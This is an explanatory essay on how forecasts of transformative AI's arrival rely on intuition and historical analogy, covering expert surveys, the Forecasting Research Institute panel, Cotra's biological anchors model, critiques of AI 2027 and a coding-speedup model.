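# Intuition and historical analogy in forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

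## What is being forecast, and what does it mean for a date to rest on intuition?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People have published forecasts of when it, or milestones close to it, will arrive since the 1950s. These forecasts are called timelines, and many rest on judgement that the forecaster cannot fully explain. People disagree about how much to trust that judgement, and the disagreement centres on two claims. The first is that dates for transformative AI mostly express a feeling that it must be far off because the problem looks very hard. The second is that the great transitions of the past, in nature and in human history, came faster and faster, so anyone who relies on that feeling will tend to predict too late a date.

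In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that researchers who put human-level AI decades away are reporting how long they feel the job would take with their current tools. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky adds that people also said fifty years when it was fifty years, and that the two situations feel the same to the forecaster. He picked these famous cases because the experts were wrong, so they cannot show how often experts are wrong.

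On its own, this argument shows only that the feeling of distance is uninformative, not that it makes forecasts too late. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both think it pushes forecasts late because people judge the difficulty by today's tools, while the work will be done with better ones. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) contrasts the usual "intuitive linear" view of history with a "historical exponential" view. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so an expert who calls something a hundred years away may be right about the amount of work but wrong about the date, which Kurzweil puts at twenty-five years away. (The correct figure is nearer thirty. If progress after t years runs at 2^(t/10) times today's rate, the total reaches a hundred years' worth of progress at today's rate at about t = 30.) To show that acceleration is nothing new,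 Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal body plans over 500 million years ago, to the World Wide Web. The gap before the next event shrinks from two billion years to fourteen years.

### The milestones

The term "transformative AI" in this sense comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky found the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions too loose to work with and added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a change on that scale. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could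 itself be the driving technology, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. A system that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough, so transformative AI need not resemble a person.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is instead defined by comparison with people, as AI that matches them across most cognitive work. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* traces the term to around 2007, when Ben Goertzel introduced it as a contrast to "narrow" AI that can only, say, play chess. Forecasters have since defined it very differently. For the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a system on the market that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical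 tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) quotes him in January 2026 requiring every human cognitive capability, including the ability to devise a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity, as well as physical skill. His fellow co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, an account of an interview from December 2025, minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Legg expects full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements, three to six years later.

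So changing only the definition can move a single forecaster's date by several years. The definition can even determine whether the event counts as having already happened. In September 2026, Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had made such claims, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

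The large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, but its definition has varied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) set a much lower bar, requiring only that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A newer definition, in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, requires superiority at every cognitive task but excludes manual tasks. Forecasters in that project gave a median of 2030, while the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues in autumn 2023 gave even odds by 2047. The two groups differ in much besides the wording, including when they answered, so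 the seventeen-year gap is not purely a disagreement about AI.

### Three stages at which to set the date

Forecasters who agree on the milestone can still be dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by its named authors, separates three stages. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people deploy it in widely used products and workflows. Then society changes, with visible effects on productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

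The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues point out, in contrast, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Their figure shows how fast people take up a tool, while the electricity figure shows how long an economy needs to reorganise around one. AI could therefore spread in months and still take years to change much. It could also shorten the later stages by helping with its own deployment, which electric motors could not do.

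The definitions above fall at different points on this line. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", which puts HLMI at the stage of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's version is closer to deployment because it requires a product on sale at a tolerable price. Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI belongs to the last stage because it requires a transition to happen, but most of his detailed definition describes what systems can do. "Transformative AI by 2040" could therefore mean either a machine in a laboratory or a transformed economy by that year, and if electricity is any guide, the two are decades apart.

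### Six ways of reaching a prediction, and where intuition gets in

An intuitive forecast is a date or probability that comes from overall judgement, without a stated procedure that another person could repeat. A model-based forecast comes from applying a stated rule to stated inputs. Few real predictions fit neatly into either category, so a finer scheme helps. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) developed one while reviewing a database of published AI predictions, and identified six methods.

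A causal model derives the outcome from the forces that produce it. In Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, for example, AI takes over a growing share of AI research, which brings better AI sooner. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. A forecaster using one might extend the steady exponential growth of computing power to the date when a machine will perform as many operations per second as a brain, and assume that AI will arrive then. The outside view gathers past cases and assumes that the new one will follow them. Kurzweil took this approach when he argued from exponential trends in chips, disks and networks that AI would also progress exponentially.

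Philosophical arguments often yield no date. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI was impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that a formal system cannot prove. Armstrong and Sotala reply that Lucas treats a working computer as an ideal logical system, when it may be as fallible as a person.

The remaining category is authority, which can be expert or non-expert. In December 2025 Hassabis said that AGI could come in five to ten years, and in October 2026 he said two to three (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). He bases the newer estimate partly on progress with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. He uses his own judgment to turn that progress into a number of years, and others have to trust it. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research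 Institute's panel are an example of non-expert authority. In spring 2026 their median date for AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts.

Only the two kinds of authority look like intuition, but intuition can enter any of the six, and it may be the whole forecast. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years drew on a year of investigation and many undocumented conversations with AI researchers. Even so, no outsider could have worked out 10 percent rather than 5 or 30 from the same material. Intuition in this sense differs from guesswork because an expert may well know things that never make it into the argument, which is why people consult experts.

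Intuition may also be an input to a forecast. Someone who forecasts AI's arrival from the computing power of the brain has to decide whether to count operations per second, neurons or synapses, and whether matching that count would be enough. Armstrong and Sotala observe that even forecasts built on measurable factors need an expert to judge why those factors matter and others do not. The rule for calculating the date can be explicit, but the date will still change if that judgement changes.

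Intuition is hardest to see in the choice of reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the new one. If building AI is like making faster chips, where the work of many engineers adds up to steady progress, it is sensible to extend the curve. If it is more like proving a famous conjecture, which waits on an idea nobody has had yet, the curve is nearly irrelevant. The past cases cannot settle which comparison is right. As Armstrong and Sotala read it, Kurzweil's earlier "Law of Time and Chaos" combines a reference class of biological evolution, technology and computing with a causal model that uses Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) as a key input. They take Kurzweil's own expertise to be the main evidence that his law is accurate.

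### What a precedent could show

Arguments from past transitions are reference-class arguments, and many of their cases come from biology. Two terms recur in these arguments. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, with variations that affect how often those copies are copied in turn. The standard example is a gene. A major transition is a change in how living things are organised or pass on information, such as the origin of cells, many-celled bodies or language.

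Even if one of these transitions resembles the arrival of transformative AI, it can support the conclusion that a threshold is near only if it provides a way to measure how far away the threshold is. For example, the gaps between events might shrink regularly, or some quantity might have reached a certain level before each earlier change and now be approaching that level for AI. Knowing that a past change was sudden or dramatic does not tell us how close the next one is.

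A precedent could instead show that change is fast once something crosses the threshold. This concerns takeoff, the period after AI reaches a level such as human ability, and the pace of takeoff has no fixed connection with its start date. One forecaster can expect human-level AI in 2030 followed by twenty years of gradual adjustment, while another can expect it in 2050 followed by upheaval within months. Someone in 1600 who knew that economic growth would speed up after the Industrial Revolution still could not have worked out from this when to expect the steam engine. Pace does affect when society changes, since that date is the date of the capability plus a lag, but forecasting it also requires a separate estimate of when the capability will arrive.

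Or a precedent could show that a long quiet period is no sign of a long wait ahead. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about AI: not knowing when it will come is different from knowing that it is far off. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives a simple model, in which someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even after a hundred failures or just before the roll that succeeds.

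The model assumes we know how many sides the die has. If we don't, a hundred rolls without a 1 are some evidence that it has a great many, and the expected wait goes up. We don't know the odds for AI, and they may be changing as more people and computing power go into the work. So a precedent of this kind can weaken the inference from "nothing yet" to "nothing soon", which removes one reason to expect a late date. It gives no reason to expect an early one, because only evidence that a threshold is near bears directly on the date.

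## How much of what experts say about AI dates is intuition?

Armstrong and Sotala, who drew up the six methods of prediction, also made the first systematic study of published AI dates. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 they classed as expert predictions with the 33 they attributed to journalists, writers and amateurs.

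The experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years, but they agreed more on how far ahead of the time of prediction AI would arrive. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing, and suspected that experts and amateurs arrive at their dates through similar psychological processes. They found that the experts did not follow the so-called Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect AI just in time to save them from their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

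### A misread column

The comparison between experts and amateurs rested on a misread spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) pointed out that the public dataset had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It had eight columns for how the predictor had reached the date, including one for "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions carried that label, and Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread it. As far as Grace could tell, the label covered experts who consulted their own intuition without further justification, along with non-experts who relied on the judgement of experts. An expert who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted as a "non-expert". Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others appear in both groups.

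So this comparison doesn't support the finding that experts do no better than amateurs. But the misread column is evidence of how much of this forecasting is intuition. If the labels are right, nearly two thirds of the dated predictions (62 of 95) came with no grounds except an expert's judgement. This estimate is loose because the label depends on what the predictor wrote on one occasion. Kurzweil, for example, sometimes mentions hardware trends and sometimes doesn't, though his date hardly changes.

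A different version of the clustering result also holds. Predictions with stated reasons fell 16 to 25 years ahead about as often as predictions without them. Perhaps the reasons have little influence on the date, and people fit them to a date they already believe. Or people who give only a date may have the same reasons in mind and leave them out. Grace leans towards the second explanation and thinks it fairly random whether someone cites reasons, but the dataset cannot show which explanation is right.

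Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, which is closer to what he and Sotala had meant to do:

| Predictor | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, and outsiders are the most doubtful. This doesn't show that insiders know better, since people who think AGI is close have more reason to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), a page from Grace's forecasting project, estimated that choosing optimistic populations makes the median date around two decades earlier. It allowed up to another decade because people are more likely to publish an early date than a late one. Armstrong called the regrouped data "incredibly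 sparse".

Some of the spread in experts' dates comes from different definitions of human-level AI, not disagreement about when it will arrive. AI Impacts quotes two researchers answering the same question about human-level AI. Pei Wang took the term to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, while Nils Nilsson took it to mean machines that can do about 80 percent of human jobs.

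### Asking thousands of researchers the same question

Surveys avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same definition, including people who would never have volunteered a date. Grace has run three large ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, for which she and her colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. In 2022 they heard from 738 researchers. In October 2023 they widened the survey to six publication venues and received 2,778 replies, 15 percent of the people they reached. The invitation was vague about the subject so that it would not attract mainly people with strong views on it.

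Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

They asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks. Another group gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues give these dates for even odds:

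| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (all occupations) | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved 13 years closer, and the date for full automation of every occupation moved 48 years closer. But in every survey the two dates are more than sixty years apart, which is hard to explain if the respondents were working them out.

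If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI. It could well come earlier, because some tasks are not part of anyone's job. Anyone whose forecasts are consistent must therefore give full automation at least as high a probability as HLMI by any given year, and averaging many such forecasts preserves the order. The surveys found the reverse. The average respondent asked about HLMI gave it even odds by 2047, while the average respondent asked about full automation gave it even odds only by 2116, 69 years later.

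Changing the form of the question while keeping the milestone fixed has a smaller effect, but one that is harder to explain away. Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of two versions. Half were given a probability and asked for the year, as in "when will there be a 50 percent chance?", and the other half were given a number of years and asked for the probability. Someone with a definite forecast should give consistent answers to both versions. Yet respondents who had to name a year put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who had to name a probability put it 34 years away.

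In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander concludes that many respondents make up an answer on the spot. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Those people understood both words but had no settled opinion, so the wording influenced their answers. Likewise, a researcher who has spent years on a computer-vision program may never have considered when machines will do everything.

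### Do "tasks" and "occupations" mean the same thing?

A reasonable reply, much of which Grace and colleagues give themselves, is that respondents may not have taken the two milestones to be equivalent. Some may think of "tasks" as desk work but associate "occupations" with plumbers and surgeons. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction not to. Only the HLMI question asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came last in a series, after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case could easily have led them to give a later date.

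These explanations could account for a good part of the 69 years. They don't explain the gap between 17 and 34 years, because both groups read the same definition of the same milestone. So the smaller gap is better evidence of intuition. It also suggests that the way someone asks for a date can change the forecast waiting time by about a factor of two.

The answers can still be informative, because people can have a real but vague sense of how far off something is, just as they can judge a distance across a field without knowing whether it is 200 metres or 300. Grace and colleagues also note that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. They tried a third way of getting a date, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then projecting that rate forward. The median was 19 years, fairly close to the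 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation. The agreement with the HLMI answer is mildly reassuring, although researchers also have to judge the distance covered by feel.

The way the answers change over time is also evidence against pure improvisation. If people always named a number of years that sounded reasonable, the predicted date would move a year later every year. Alexander checked this for the 32 narrower milestones in the first two surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. Over six years, the typical date moved three years later, halfway between what would happen if people kept to the same date and if they kept to the same number of years away. The HLMI date barely moved in that time, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents were evidently reacting to events.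 The date for full automation is much less stable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, a period of rapid progress in AI, and then 48 years earlier, which is hard to explain as the result of a calculation.

### A panel that has to give reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel partly fixes the problem of snap answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer a new set of questions each month. The experts are highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write an average of 92 words explaining their reasons. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

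More effort hasn't brought agreement. Murphy and colleagues found that 49 percent of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and 51 percent from differences between people. These figures cover the panel's early questions on matters such as electricity use and mathematics benchmarks, where one might expect less room for taste than on the date of AGI.

In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked the panel when AGI would arrive, defining it as a commercial system that beats top professionals at non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a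 median year of 2047.

The panel's 2050 figure leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and even odds only in the late 2050s. That is surprisingly late compared with the 2047 that conference authors gave for HLMI in 2023. The panel's milestone is easier in most respects, since it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the worker, and the panel answered after two and a half more years of fast progress. Different people answered the two surveys, so nobody has contradicted themselves, but the gap is a reason not to treat either date as a measurement.

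The panel's own wording has also drawn criticism. An early question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and the first version of the report gave the average expert's probabilities as 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard argued that the lack of a slower option could lead respondents to forecast faster progress. Connacher Murphy replied that the question was only about which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

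Bouchard's later objection was more damaging. The question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose each scenario, not how probable each scenario was. Someone who is sure that the panel will split 60 to 40 should answer 60, but so might someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 40 percent chance that nobody will. The same number can therefore reflect quite different beliefs about AI. The institute accepted the point and reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from those answers. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree.

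### Is the disagreement really about history?

If experts with time to think still disagree, they may be disagreeing about something other than AI. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is fundamentally a philosophical one about how technology changes over history, and that technical knowledge cannot settle it. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it for various reasons.

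The camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we could recognise it if it did. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict; the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his forecast to ten years, while Kurzweil traces trends back to the Big Bang. The third is whether innovation speeds up, holds steady or stalls in the long run, which depends on whether new ideas outpace the bottlenecks that each advance brings. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis look at much the same historical data but disagree about whether it shows an exponential or the steep middle part of an S-curve that will flatten out.

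Fisher and Severini are suspicious of expert surveys because the respondents may have absorbed Kurzweil's way of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's kind of argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys instead. But if the respondents already thought like Kurzweil, the surveys would only have made that thinking look more scientific. Fisher and Severini note that about 68 percent of the respondents in one set of polls came from conferences the pollsters had organised. This is a fair criticism of those polls, but it applies less to the 2023 survey, which went to everyone who had published at six mainstream venues and whose address could be found.

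Some of the newer evidence supports their view. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. If technical knowledge decided the forecasts, these groups should differ. Sarma and colleagues report that people with the same training, in the same organisation and with the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. In the most direct test, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) broke down experts' disagreement about what AI will do to the economy. Most of it came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress.

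That last result supports Fisher and Severini on their question of whether AI will transform society, but it doesn't apply to when the capability will arrive. Even the disagreement about effects may be an empirical one about how firms adopt new tools, rather than one about the philosophy of history.

On dates, the surveys fit the thesis less well. Researchers did not revise their view of history in the fourteen months before October 2023, but they moved their forecasts for HLMI 13 years earlier, and the obvious cause is what they had seen AI do. Fisher and Severini could answer that everyone moved together while the old differences remained. The framing experiment is harder for them to explain. Respondents were divided at random, so both halves must have held much the same mix of views about history and technology, yet one half gave a waiting time twice as long as the other. Prominent writers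 like Kurzweil and Modis have theories of technological change that they can defend at length. Many of the researchers who fill in surveys probably have no such theory, and much of the spread in their dates may come from not having thought about the question before.

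## Do quantitative models take the intuition out?

Survey respondents can give a date without calculating it, but anyone can redo a published model's calculation with other inputs. Two models have dominated the discussion of AI timelines, one from 2020 and one that its makers still revise every few months. Both are old enough to check against later events.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody would be able to pay for it. She counted computation in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of the day, had taken about 10^23 of them to train. Nobody knew the figure for a transformative system, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, the "anchors", and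 weighted each by how plausible she found it:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, on tasks of hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, on tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
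| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that all nervous systems have computed since neurons appeared | 10% |

She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that all the animals alive at a typical moment perform about 10^25 operations a second, mostly in tiny worms, and that about 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. (Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10^45, which doesn't fit this arithmetic.) Evolution reached human intelligence by blind search, so the figure makes more sense as an upper bound than as a best guess. Even as an upper bound it might be too low, because it leaves out the animals' environment, which might take more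 computation to simulate than their brains. Still, the anchor turns a precedent from nature into a quantity that one can compare with today's computers, which most such precedents don't offer.

The other half of the model is about supply. Cotra multiplied how much a developer will spend by how many operations a dollar buys and by how efficiently algorithms use those operations, to get "effective compute". A new method that halves the computation needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the weighted share of the anchors' estimates that are below the effective compute available by that year. That chance reached 50 percent around 2050.

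The weights on the anchors are the most obviously subjective part, but they have little effect on the forecast date. Alexander points out that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so a model with only the medium-horizon anchor gives nearly the same date.

### Do the anchors constrain the date?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the computation done by a brain or by evolution is very weak evidence of when people will build AGI, because engineers won't build it the way biology did. A brain also runs on about twenty watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by predicting when computers will draw twenty watts. In his view, the computation a task needs depends on how well the builder understands it, and one new idea could cut the requirement enormously. He also noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away, the same distance that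 many earlier forecasters had predicted.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how much of the model this undermines. In a comment, Carl Shulman defended the attention to computation. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few, so computing power was the biggest source of change and deserved the most careful modelling. Vanessa Kosoy allowed that the anchors might work as upper bounds, because AI will match biology at the same level of computation if biology uses the best possible algorithm, and will get there sooner if biology uses a worse one. But she saw no reason to believe the brain-sized-network anchors, which carry 65 percent of the weight, because today's algorithms might stop improving with scale and future ones might need quite different amounts of computation. Jacob Cannell complained that most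 readers would never adjust the inputs and just take away the default median.

A more general defence of the model is that even a weak one makes its assumptions easier to criticise. Cotra's method has held up well, since progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, and Alexander finds no change of paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. Her date has held up badly because she set the growth rate too low. In 2025, John Crox reviewed a later version of the model by Tom Davidson and compared its inputs with data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year rather than the 30 percent Cotra assumed. With the corrected numbers, Crox's estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2030.

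Cotra based her 30 percent on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. She lowered the rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step, and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component.

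A rough calculation shows how much difference the adjustment made. Cotra thought there was about an even chance that 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. At 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 22 years. (Cotra's own date was later because she assumed that growth in spending would slow.) At 10.7-fold, it takes under 12. With the unadjusted 68 percent, it would have taken 18, so using the data instead of her judgement would have removed less than four years of the ten-year difference. The data were also a poor guide, because they measured progress on an old, easy task, and algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Choosing image classifiers as the reference class was itself a matter of intuition.

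Critics could at least locate the error, which would have been impossible if Cotra had only said "about 2050, in my judgement". The blogger nostalgebraist objected early on that the elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, and mentioned the thinly researched forecast for algorithms almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra should have treated such inputs as ranges instead of single values. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026, and wider ranges would have raised that chance.

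### titotal's critique of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Not all of the forecasters expected this so soon. According to *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028, and others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

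One of the models behind the AI 2027 scenario extended a trend in the "time horizons" of AI systems, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

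The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether AI can now do tasks that take an hour or only a second. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly on how good AI is today, and titotal found little evidence for that shape, since several quite different curves fitted METR's few data points. He objected to people basing life decisions on rough models, but not to rough models as such.

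Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, and his colleagues had a reason for the curve. A system that can do a month's work may need little extra skill to do two months' work, and one that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. These points support some acceleration, but the figure of 10 percent doesn't follow from them. Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points but defended the use of judgement. He argued that where data can't settle a parameter, a forecaster's best guess is better than leaving the consideration out, and that people who reject the model still have to plan around some date.

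Lifland also always applied his own judgment to the model's output. He put his median for a "superhuman coder" at 2030 when the model gave December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't thought of. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate and that he was glad he had made the adjustment. Three months later he expected an even more demanding milestone in 2027. His instinct may have been sound at the time, but this one case can't show that intuition improves on a model.

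### The coding-speedup model, worked through

By then, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement about the curve's shape could lead to vastly different predictions, and had proposed instead to track how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, at which point the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

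The simple version has three inputs. A speedup of 1x means no help at all, so what grows is the excess over 1. If the speedup today is s, the excess doubles every d months and the target is S, the wait in months is

d × log2((S − 1) / (s − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were a present speedup of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

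| Speedup now | Doubling time of the excess | Target | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

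All of these values appear in the group's own discussion of the evidence. Nobody has ever seen a 20x speedup, but the choice of target hardly matters, because going from 20x to 32x takes less than one more doubling. The present speedup, which people could in principle measure today, matters a great deal.

Measuring how much AI speeds up developers has proved hard. The 1.04x estimate comes from an experiment by METR (2026), in which ten developers from an earlier study and 47 new ones named their tasks in advance, then did some with AI and some without. The experiment produced estimates between 1.04x and 1.2x. But developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, because they would have had to do some tasks without it, so METR thinks the true figure could be much higher. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

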